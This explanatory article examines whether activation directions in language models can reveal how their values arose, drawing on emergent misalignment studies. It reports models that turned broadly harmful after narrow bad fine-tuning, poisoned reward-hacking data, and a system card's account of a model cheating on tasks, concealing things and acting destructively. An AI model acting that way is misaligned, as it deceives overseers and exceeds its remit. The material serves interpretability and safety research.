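# What linear directions in a model's activations can and cannot show about the origin of its values

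## Directions, dispositions and the question of origin

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute each next word. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of these numbers that tracks a disposition, meaning a stable tendency across many prompts to refuse, to flatter the user or to recommend harm. The direction describes the model as it is now, but where the disposition came from is a question about how the model was trained. People can easily confuse the two because a direction that predicts and controls a behaviour looks very much like an explanation of it.

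In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a 2024 chat model, on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked the model for ten ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers compared activations before and after such training across 2.1 million candidate directions, and named one that rose sharply the "toxic persona". Adding this direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them.

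Suppose an auditor receives the car-advice model without any record of its training, finds the toxic persona direction, and must report where the tendency came from. The direction is real and it works, but Wang and colleagues produced the same tendency with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and mathematics, and with insecure code. They found the toxic persona active in every misaligned model they examined. A high reading is therefore consistent with training on wrong car advice, wrong legal advice or several other kinds of data. These are rival histories, meaning different courses of training that could each have produced the auditor's model.

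### From activations to a direction

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word). The activations discussed here usually come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines this as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the token's original embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Each layer reads from the sum through a linear map and adds its result back in. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, the sum has 5,120 entries, and 48 layers add to it in turn. This additive design makes it easy to intervene by adding or removing a vector, but it does not guarantee that the model represents a property such as harmfulness along a single direction.

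The simplest way to look for such a direction is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations on examples that have the property, averages them again on examples that lack it, and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, for instance, took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, found the difference between the two averages for each prompt, and averaged the 50 differences to get a vector d. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r, which is the direction.

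A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the misaligned answers have mean activation μ₊ = (5, 4) and the aligned ones have mean μ₋ = (2, 0). Then d = μ₊ − μ₋ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = d/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a new activation x = (2, 1) is its dot product with r, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The aligned mean projects to 1.2 and the misaligned mean to 6.2, so x is closer to the aligned mean along r. A rule that classifies every activation projecting above the midpoint, 3.7, as misaligned is a probe, a simple readout that predicts a property from activations.

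*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) gives formulas for two interventions that use the same vector. Steering replaces x with x + αr, where α sets the strength. With α = 5, the example becomes (5, 5) and its projection rises from 2 to 7. Ablation replaces x with x − (x·r)r, which here gives (0.8, −0.6) and reduces the projection to zero. The researcher then lets the model generate text from the altered activations and checks whether its behaviour changes.

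Every number in this calculation comes from the finished model. The researcher chose the contrasting examples, which need not resemble anything in the training data, and the formula has no term for time. Two training runs that ended with the same pair of means would yield the same d, even if the runs themselves had been very different.

### The stages of training

For a language model, a history is mostly a sequence of training stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the next phase, post-training, into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses to sample requests. Preference training uses comparisons in which one response is preferred to another. Its older form, PPO, first trains a separate reward model on the comparisons and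 then optimises the language model against it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, rewards correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics or coding.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Many of the experiments on dispositions also use LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the model's original weights stay frozen. Someone who has the base model and the adapter separately can directly compare the model before and after that training, but an auditor who has only the final weights cannot.

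### What stands in for a value

Researchers measure a model's values indirectly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) treats them as latent positions and measures the stances expressed in the model's answers. It samples five answers to each question, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and uses GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer expresses support, neutrality or opposition. It defines the model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance across its answers on that topic, so the measure covers only expressed stances. A model that averages 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose would be mostly neutral on immigration.

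Research on misalignment relies mainly on a judge, a second language model that grades free-form answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The paper also subtracts the base model's rate of bad behaviour. If r is that rate and r′ is the rate after fine-tuning, it reports (r′ − r)/(1 − r), so a rise from 0.50 to 0.75 counts as 0.5, half of the largest rise possible. This subtraction is essential for a question about origin, because a training stage can have caused only what changed during it.

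A third measure needs no judge at test time. The researcher fixes one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt, then subtracts the model's log-probability for the aligned answer from its log-probability for the misaligned one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) prefers this margin for weakly misaligned models, partly because it registers small shifts and partly because, unlike a judged rate, it is differentiable.

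These measures can give different results for the same model. On nine test prompts, Haseeb and Tahir's medical-advice model gave misaligned answers 38.9% of the time, yet its average margin was −0.009, a very slight lean toward the aligned answers. Models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues compared 104 fine-tuned models on eight behaviours, including deception and sycophancy. In pairs of models with identical overall rates, the largest gap on any one behaviour was typically 0.28 on a normalised scale, four times what resampling the test items would produce. An auditor who asks where "the misalignment" came from therefore needs to specify which measured quantity they mean, since two of them may have different origins.

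### Emergent misalignment as the test case

Researchers usually study these questions using emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, which the users had neither requested nor been warned about. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Nadaf reports that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on a preregistered set of 48. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, and the difference between the two shows how much the choice of questions matters.

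*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls for this result. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The code in the second control was nearly the same as in the original experiment, and only the reason for writing it differed. The misalignment therefore seemed to come from something the insecure code implied, and not from the code alone.

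In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data does misbehave broadly when the test prompt mentions an educational purpose. The original control showed no broad misbehaviour because its test questions contained no such cue. The effect also varies widely between models. In the eight open-weight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight selected questions, although it did make discriminatory answers more common. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misalignment had seemed easy to reverse with a few good examples largely because of response length.

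Emergent misalignment can still serve as a test case, and it is especially useful because the experimenters created the model's training history and so know it. Researchers can also check a method for finding origins against a known answer by using a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known disposition.

### Four questions about origin

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the question of why a model gave a certain output on a certain input from the question of why it developed the behaviour at all. Steering and ablation provide evidence about the first question. The auditor has to answer the second, which contains at least four questions, about stage, data, process and intent, and the answer to one does not imply the answers to the others.

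Bhatia and colleagues tested checkpoints throughout post-training to find which stage produced the disposition. In these models, supervised fine-tuning set most of the measured values. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Preference training on standard datasets then changed little.

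Knowing which training stage produced a value does not identify the data responsible. The same base model, fine-tuned instead on a synthetic instruction set, Alpaca, moved only 0.01 toward neutrality and 0.15 toward support. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat moves the model toward neutrality because its responses come from GPT-3.5, which tends to give noncommittal answers. If they are right, the neutrality can be traced further back to GPT-3.5's own training, and "the WildChat data" is a correct but incomplete answer.

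Process concerns how the data acted on the weights. Different algorithms can produce different values from the same preference data. Training on one standard dataset moved the support stance on climate change by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.01 under DPO. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in the reasoning model o3-mini. The only training signal was a grader's score for giving wrong answers, so the model had no bad responses to imitate. Process also covers whether training built the tendency or strengthened something already present. Nadaf argues that emergent misalignment arises in the second way.

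The remaining factor is intent, which differs in kind from the others. Insecure code might enter a training set because a researcher wanted a model organism, because an attacker planted it, or because someone scraped a repository of carelessly written code. If the examples and their order were identical in all three cases, the weights could be identical too, and then examining activations would not tell the cases apart. This intent is also distinct from the intent implied by the data. The educational control changed the implied intent by changing what the requests suggested about the person making them, while the experimenters' own purpose stayed the same.

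### What it means for training data to cause a disposition

Stage, data and process are causal matters, and the literature on training-data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behaviour, has a definition of cause to offer. Let D be the training set, z a part of it, θ(D) the model that results from training on D, and m whatever one measures, such as a misalignment rate. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, state the classical notion of influence as

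Inf(z) = m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z))

If training with a batch of examples gives a misalignment rate of 20%, and the same training without it gives 1%, the influence of the batch is 19 percentage points. The batch is a cause of the disposition in the sense that retraining without it changes the disposition. A batch can be a single example or a large group, and its size matters. Dropping one insecure program out of 6,000 would presumably barely change the misalignment rate, even if the 6,000 together produce the whole effect. Since retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, methods such as influence functions estimate the influence from gradients instead.

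As written, the definition assumes that training on D always gives the same model, but the initial weights and the order of the batches are partly random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare the distribution of results over many runs that include z with the distribution over runs that exclude it. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs, an effect that comparing averages would have missed. If an auditor has only one run with the suspect data and one without, a difference between them may be due to chance.

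A claim that a model would not have acquired a disposition without certain training data must also specify the counterfactual. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that an influence score depends on three choices: the behaviour measured, the change made to the data, and the retraining imagined to follow. Even with an image classifier simple enough for them to compute the answers almost exactly, changing any one of these choices could reorder the examples by influence. In the insecure-code experiment, deleting the 6,000 examples, replacing them with secure code, and keeping the code but changing the stated reason for it are three different counterfactuals. The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the behaviour, and the educational control tests whether the stated reason matters.

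Biderman and colleagues draw a distinction that an auditor can hardly avoid, between what a training recipe tends to produce and how much each example contributed to a particular model. Researchers can study the first by reshuffling the data and retraining, and the second by holding the actual run fixed, where examples seen late in training tend to count for more. A dataset might reliably cause a disposition across reruns yet have contributed little to the model under investigation, because something else had already produced the disposition there.

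Finally, whether a training example causes a behavior depends on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of reward hacking (gaming a test instead of solving the task), each under a system prompt that told the model only to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers under that prompt about 7% of the time, no more than before training, so an auditor who tested these examples alone would have cleared them. When the researchers added clean examples under an ordinary prompt, so that only a fifth of the data was bad, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%. The increase disappears without the clean examples, so by the counterfactual definition they are among its causes, even though they are harmless themselves.

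## What a difference-of-means direction measures

A difference of means compares two sets of activations inside one finished model, whereas a claim about origin compares courses of training. Several calculations lie between the two. The training history H, including its random choices, determines the weights θ. The weights determine the activations A on the prompts that the researcher runs, and those activations determine the direction d:

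H → θ → A → d

Each arrow gives one output for each input, but different inputs can give the same output. If two histories lead to the same result at any arrow, every later calculation is the same for both, and no analysis of d can tell them apart. A direction alone therefore can't determine the origin of a model's values, though this argument doesn't show how often different histories lead to the same result in practice.

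### How different histories can give the same direction

Intent is the clearest example of information lost in the step from training to weights, because the same examples in the same order give the same weights whatever the reason for including them.

The choice of prompts limits which differences in models' weights appear in their activations. Each token has its own input embedding, so changing the embedding of a token that never occurs in the prompts leaves every activation on those prompts unchanged. If two models differ only in how they respond to a trigger word, an auditor who never uses that word would calculate the same direction for both. The same could happen with the GPT-4.1 model of Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, which misbehaved broadly only when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

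Averaging also discards how individual answers vary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a misaligned mean of (5, 4) and an aligned mean of (2, 0) gave d = (3, 4). Suppose two models share that aligned mean, but one has two misaligned answers at (5, 4), while the other has one at (8, 8) and one at (2, 0). Both models give d = (3, 4), although one of the second model's misaligned answers is exactly at the aligned mean. Dividing d by its length then discards the size of the gap, since (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same unit vector.

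Two real training runs hardly ever end with identical weights, so the weights probably retain a good deal about their history. The direction retains less. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct it consists of 5,120 numbers, calculated from a model with about 14 billion. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point exact. If the researcher fixes the prompts without reference to the history, then

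I(H; d) ≤ I(H; A) ≤ I(H; θ)

where I(H; X) is the amount of information that X provides about H. The inequality sets a ceiling on what a direction can reveal, but the amount it does reveal in a given case depends on how much d varies from one history to another.

### Weighing rival histories

Bayes' rule turns that variation into a test. For two histories H₁ and H₂,

P(H₁ | d) / P(H₂ | d) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(d | H₁) / P(d | H₂)]

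The left side is the odds between the histories after seeing the direction. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A direction is evidence for one history only if it would probably look different under the other.

Suppose an auditor has narrowed the candidates to wrong car advice and wrong legal advice, and considers them equally likely. The auditor fine-tunes 100 copies of the base model on each kind of data and counts how many show a given feature. The numbers in this table are invented.

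| Feature of the audited model | Car-advice copies with the feature | Legal-advice copies with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of car advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona direction strongly active | 96 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Misalignment direction close to a car-repair direction | 80 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 20 | 0.95 |

In this invented case, an active toxic persona gives the auditor almost no new evidence about the origin of the misbehaviour, however well it predicts and controls that misbehaviour. Closeness to a car-repair direction would be much better evidence, because legal advice rarely produces it. The real toxic persona seems to have the same limitation, since Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found it active in every misaligned model they examined, and even separately trained models can share such directions.

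To get the final odds, the auditor has to multiply the likelihood ratio of 20 by the prior odds. If purchase records made legal advice nine times as likely as car advice, the final odds would be 20 to 9 in favor of car advice, a probability of 0.69. The ratio also applies only to the histories that the auditor compared. If wrong advice about motorcycles produced the same feature in 70 of 100 copies, the ratio between cars and motorcycles would be 80/70, or 1.14. The auditor would then have strong evidence against legal advice but almost none about whether the advice concerned cars or motorcycles.

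The auditor also can't multiply ratios from measurements that aren't independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the same running sum, so measuring a direction at ten of them is closer to repeating one measurement ten times. If each layer gives a ratio of 2, multiplying them gives 1,024, which overstates the combined evidence.

### The choice of contrast examples

The direction d depends partly on which examples the researcher compares, and the effect of that choice can look like a trace of training. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents harmfulness and the second represents whether the text is about cars. Harmful answers about cars average (5, 4), harmless answers about cooking average (2, 0), and their difference is again (3, 4). The second coordinate is large because only the harmful answers are about cars. If the harmless answers were also about cars, with mean (2,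 4), the difference would be (3, 0). Any model that distinguishes cars from cooking would produce a large second coordinate in the first comparison, whatever its training, so an auditor could not use it as evidence that the model learned its harmfulness from car advice.

Examples matched for topic can still differ in length, tone or the form of the question. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of writing the contrast prompts. All seven produced vectors that steered behaviour as intended on average, but the vectors often had the opposite effect on individual samples and often pointed in different directions from one another. A model can therefore have several "sycophancy directions", depending on the prompts. If two laboratories report different directions, their models may have different histories, or the laboratories may have used different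 prompts. A likelihood ratio is meaningful only when the prompts, layer and token positions are the same for every model compared.

### Directions that predict a behaviour without producing it

Tracing the source of a direction will reveal the source of a behaviour only if the direction helps produce that behaviour. High predictive accuracy does not establish that it does. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of the model's working, linear probes could predict with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be correct, meaning that a randomly chosen correct attempt would score above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 94% of the time.

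The researchers then steered the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) along correctness directions found by three methods. On 256 new puzzles, the best result for a difference of means was five answers corrected and four spoiled. A vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely corrected five and spoiled three, and a probe vector applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Steering changed the length of the working and the amount of backtracking, but it did not make the model better at the puzzle. Correctness in a search problem may be unusually hard to change by steering, which often works for refusal or harmful advice. The experiment shows that steering along a direction that predicts a property can fail to change that property, but it does not show how often this happens for dispositions.

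In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found a direction whose removal had the opposite effect from what its apparent role suggested. They studied Pythia 160M, a small open model with public checkpoints, on unfinished sentences that name one person twice and another once. In one of them, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands somebody a drink, so the correct continuation is Mary, the name that appears once. Early in training, the model tends to predict the repeated name, and at its worst checkpoint it picks the correct name only 31.7% of the time, well below chance.

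A linear probe found a direction in the activation at the second mention that represents "this name has appeared before". Subtracting this direction lowered accuracy on the 300 test prompts from 0.317 (95 correct choices) to 0.297 at half strength, 0.290 at full strength, 0.270 at double strength and 0.230 (69 correct choices) at four times full strength. If the model's error came from wrongly using this direction to promote the name, subtracting it should have raised accuracy.

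Dahiya and Blondin repeated the subtraction with a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, a random direction orthogonal to the original and five other random directions, all of the same length. Accuracy stayed roughly flat in every control, so the fall is not explained by damage from subtracting any vector. The duplication direction did affect behaviour, but it was helping to restrain the error. They fitted it on the same prompts they used for the test, which could exaggerate how readable it is but would not obviously explain why removing it lowered accuracy.

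Other interventions identified a better candidate, a set of 21 attention heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without repetition raised the score of the correct name relative to the repeated one. An auditor who had stopped at the probe would have searched the training data for the wrong thing, whatever taught the model to notice repetition. An auditor with only the final weights would not have known there was an error to trace, because by the end of training the model chooses the right name almost every time.

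Steering and ablation also test different things. Successful steering shows that adding the direction at a given strength is enough to produce a behaviour, but a large added vector can do this through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Ablation tests whether the model normally relies on the direction, although other components can sometimes compensate for its removal. Evidence from both makes the direction a much better place to start looking for its origin, but does not show what that origin is.

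### Whether a steering effect determines a unique vector

Even a vector that steers well may be one of many that would steer equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a proof of this. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives that describes how each logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If h is the activation, o(h) the logits and α the steering strength, then for small α

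o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

The null space of J contains every vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to v doesn't change the approximated effect, because J(v + v₀) = Jv. For example, if J keeps only the first two of three coordinates, then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9) have the same effect. Adding any multiple of a nonzero v₀ also leaves the effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors non-identifiable for this reason.

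The algebra is correct for one prompt and a small step, but their definition of equivalence requires identical outputs for every prompt and every strength. A vector with no first-order effect can still change the outputs at a larger scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that write almost entirely into an effective null space of the matrix that produces the logits, so they add length to the residual stream with little direct effect on any logit. Language models normalise the length of the final activation, so extra length shrinks everything else. For example, suppose the final activation is (3, 4, 0) and the third coordinate does not affect the logits. Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8) in the first two coordinates. A tiny step along the third coordinate has no first-order effect on the length, but a step of 12 raises the length to 13 and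 reduces the first two coordinates to about (0.23, 0.31). The logits shrink in proportion and the model becomes less confident. The proof therefore does not extend to steering at the strengths that researchers use.

It is also unclear whether J has a sizeable null space. J has roughly 50,000 rows for the vocabulary and 4,000 columns for the activation, so its shape doesn't force it to have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath report a rank of 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B, but they compute the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, not from J. A covariance matrix from 200 prompts cannot have a rank above 200, so at least 3,896 of Llama's dimensions would have appeared to be in the null space regardless of how the model used them. Shifting an activation along a direction may still have a large effect even if activations rarely vary along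 it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the link between the two spaces is unproven.

Direct measurements support a weaker claim. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) follows small changes through Llama 3.1 8B to the final residual stream, and reports an effective rank of about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all the layers together. Effective rank measures how concentrated the response is, so a low value doesn't mean that the other directions have no effect. If one direction carried 97% of the squared response and thirty others carried 0.1% each, the effective rank would be about 1.3, even though all 31 would have some effect. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also found very uneven sensitivity in GPT-2 Small. They explain that skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, preserve directions that the normalisation inside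 a layer would discard, so the null space is only approximate.

The proof also requires the near-null directions to be the same for every prompt, and the evidence for this is less favourable. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated how many dimensions affect Gemma-2-2B's output on average over ordinary text, so a direction counts if it matters on enough of the prompts. Their estimate at layer 12 was 1,990 out of 2,304. This is very uncertain, since the interval runs from 545 to 5,130, with an upper end above the model's total, and a cruder measure gave about 280. If the main estimate is roughly right, directions that matter little on one prompt often matter on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts cannot remove the ambiguity, but their argument assumes that the prompts share a null space.

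Their experiments do not settle the matter either. They calculated vectors for formality, politeness and humour at a middle layer of each model, using 50 pairs of instructions, such as requests for a formal and a casual message on the same subject. They then added a random component orthogonal to the vector, generated text on 100 new prompts and scored it, mainly by counting characteristic words. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and type of prompt, the scores from the original and altered vectors differed by 0.21 to 0.63 standard deviations, with a mean of 0.35. In some other conditions they differed by about 0.7. The larger differences make it doubtful that the vectors are equivalent.

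A random vector orthogonal to v is not a null vector, and the size of the one added to v is hard to judge. The paper describes a component of unit length but doesn't give the length of v. It also describes choosing a size that keeps the total length about the same, which by Pythagoras' theorem permits only a small addition. A component one fifth as long as v would lengthen it by 2% and turn it by only 11 degrees, so similar behaviour would not be surprising.

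The most useful check is a comparison with the unsteered model, which the paper makes for the logits. Relative to that baseline, the orthogonal perturbation moved the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did, so the later layers clearly responded to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare steering to a steady wind and the perturbation to turbulence, which may carry similar energy but pushes in no consistent direction. This reasonably explains why formality scores barely moved, but it means that the scoring method missed the change, while their proof requires that there be no change.

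Small steering effects could also explain the paper's most striking comparison. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.54, about 123 degrees apart, produced scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. A large null space could produce this result. If both vectors have unit length and exactly the same first-order effect, at least 77% of each one's squared length must lie in the null space. But two vectors would also look equivalent if both barely changed the score, or if they moved it slightly in opposite directions. Separating these explanations requires each vector's own change from the unsteered score, which the logit baseline does not measure. Activation plateaus, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) discusses, are another possible explanation. These are regions around normal activations where small perturbations have little effect downstream, so a vector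 that seems harmless can have a substantial effect once it pushes activations outside the plateau.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's warning is still useful: successful steering does not prove that a vector is the model's own representation of a trait. This differs from the many-to-one argument about history. They hold the model fixed and ask whether its behaviour determines one vector, while an auditor asks whether a vector determines one history. Given a model and a set of examples, the difference of means returns exactly one d, even if many other vectors would steer equally well. Even if d were the only vector that worked, two histories could still produce it. A component of d with no effect on behaviour might also differ between histories, which would make it valuable as evidence of origin despite being useless for steering.

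### Inferring history from reference models

The best reply to the many-to-one argument is that auditors do not need a one-to-one relationship. Doctors can infer a disease from symptoms that several diseases share because they have seen many patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed. Similarly, with enough reference models of known history, a researcher could train a classifier to estimate history from directions, and could estimate the likelihood ratios from data instead of inventing them. The mathematics does not rule this out, and some directions do encode the order in which a model saw its training data.

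Directions would need to mean the same thing in every reference model. Copies of one base model with different fine-tuning nearly meet this requirement, but separately pretrained models may use different coordinates for the same computation. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that one can multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and have the next layer undo it, which changes the direction but not the model's outputs. Comparing separately pretrained models therefore requires a map between their activation spaces, and errors in that map could be mistaken for differences in training history.

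Each history would also need repeated runs, since chance alone can produce large differences. Dahiya and Blondin examined nine more versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. All nine went through the period when they ranked the wrong name above the right one, but their lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. A researcher with one run per history could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of different data.

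The number of reference models limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a feature appears in all 20 models with one history and in none of 20 with another. The observed ratio between the two rates is infinite, but at the usual 95% level, 20 absences are compatible with a true rate of up to 14%, and 20 appearances with a true rate as low as 86%. The auditor can therefore safely claim a ratio of about 6. Supporting a ratio of 100 would take hundreds of models.

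The classifier would have to identify the history of models trained on car-advice data that no reference model had used. Testing it only on new prompts would not be enough, because it might have learned the quirks of one dataset, such as the style of the model that wrote the bad answers. The collection would also have to include models trained on mixtures of clean and bad examples, since Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of bad ones. The classifier would also need an output for models that match none of the known histories. Otherwise it will assign every unfamiliar model to the nearest known history, perhaps with high confidence.

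A library of reference models made with small fine-tuning runs is practical to build, since Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues have already compared 104 fine-tuned models. Reference models for a disposition that arose in pretraining would take far more compute, because each would require a separate pretraining run. An auditor with such a library would also have little reason to use directions alone, since the full activations and weights contain at least as much information about the model's history.

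## Was the direction there before the suspected training?

An auditor who has a checkpoint from before the suspected training can check whether the direction already existed. The auditor extracts the direction at the earlier checkpoint, using the same prompts, layer and token positions as at the later one, and compares the two directions. The auditor then steers with the direction and ablates it at both checkpoints to see how it affects behaviour at each.

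The direction is new if nothing in the earlier checkpoint's activations separates the contrasting examples and adding the later direction to them does not produce the behaviour. Training strengthened the direction if the earlier model already relied on it a little, so that ablating it makes that model misbehave less often, and ordinary activations project further along it after training. The third possibility is that the direction already existed but the model's ordinary behaviour did not depend on it until after training. The earlier model would then represent the property, and might even act on it when steered.

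None of these outcomes rules out the suspected training as the cause. If a model never misbehaved before a training stage and misbehaves 28% of the time after it, the stage caused the change, whether it created a new direction or used an existing one.

A high probe score at the earlier checkpoint is weak evidence that the direction was already there. Different words have different embeddings from the start of training, so a probe can tell two datasets apart by their vocabulary. In an exploratory study of 39 checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at each checkpoint. The resulting directions separated held-out prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. When Maruyama and Pace used a language model to reword the test prompts, the early scores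 fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The auditor has to measure the causal effect at both checkpoints because training can change it. Suppose a direction raises the rate of some behaviour by 0.10 per unit of activation, and its average activation is 2, so it contributes 0.20. If training raises the average activation to 3 but halves the effect to 0.05, the contribution falls to 0.15. An auditor who measured only activations would wrongly conclude that the contribution had grown.

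Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it announced in April 2026. According to the model's system card, researchers took transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but it concealed things and acted destructively somewhat less often. The comparison is imperfect because a transcript written by a post-trained model may lead the pretrained model into misbehaviour it would not have started by itself.

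The researchers then looked for the internal cause using features, which are directions found by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few interpretable parts. The researchers could rarely attribute the changes to particular features, because the features' causal effects often changed during post-training. They also found no clear relation between a feature's steering effect and how far its activation had shifted. In some settings, even within one model, moderate steering along a feature for a forbidden action made the action more likely, while stronger steering made the model refuse. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, which suggested that training had directly reinforced closely related actions.

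### A persona subspace older than the misalignment

Nadaf (July 2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind for emergent misalignment. The test used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any misalignment training, to look for a subspace (all combinations of a few directions) that represents what kind of person is speaking. The model first generated a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

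Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means identical, the subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average (an angle of about 45 degrees), compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The comparison with chance makes the result look stronger than it is, though, because the same procedure with formal and casual descriptions gave subspaces that overlapped even more, at 0.801. The low overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared subspaces for style (0.182) and topic (0.097) is a better sign that Nadaf had found something specific.

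With the subspace fixed, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on narrow bad data while projecting the subspace out of the activations on every forward pass. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to 0.0% on all 83 groups of test prompts. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf got the same result after first removing the persona subspace's partial overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character, which suggests that the projection didn't work by disturbing that character.

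Nadaf also added the subspace to the original model's activations without fine-tuning the model. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The original model could therefore already turn this activity into misaligned answers, although it gave none without the added subspace, which fits the description "present and newly used" well.

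The injection is more convincing evidence than the projection during training, which had a serious side effect. Nadaf had required the model to keep learning the narrow task, but its score for following the bad training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The projection may have stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour at all, which would explain why nothing spread to other topics. The score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so any intervention that improves the answers will lower it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the projection stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour or only kept that behaviour from spreading to other topics.

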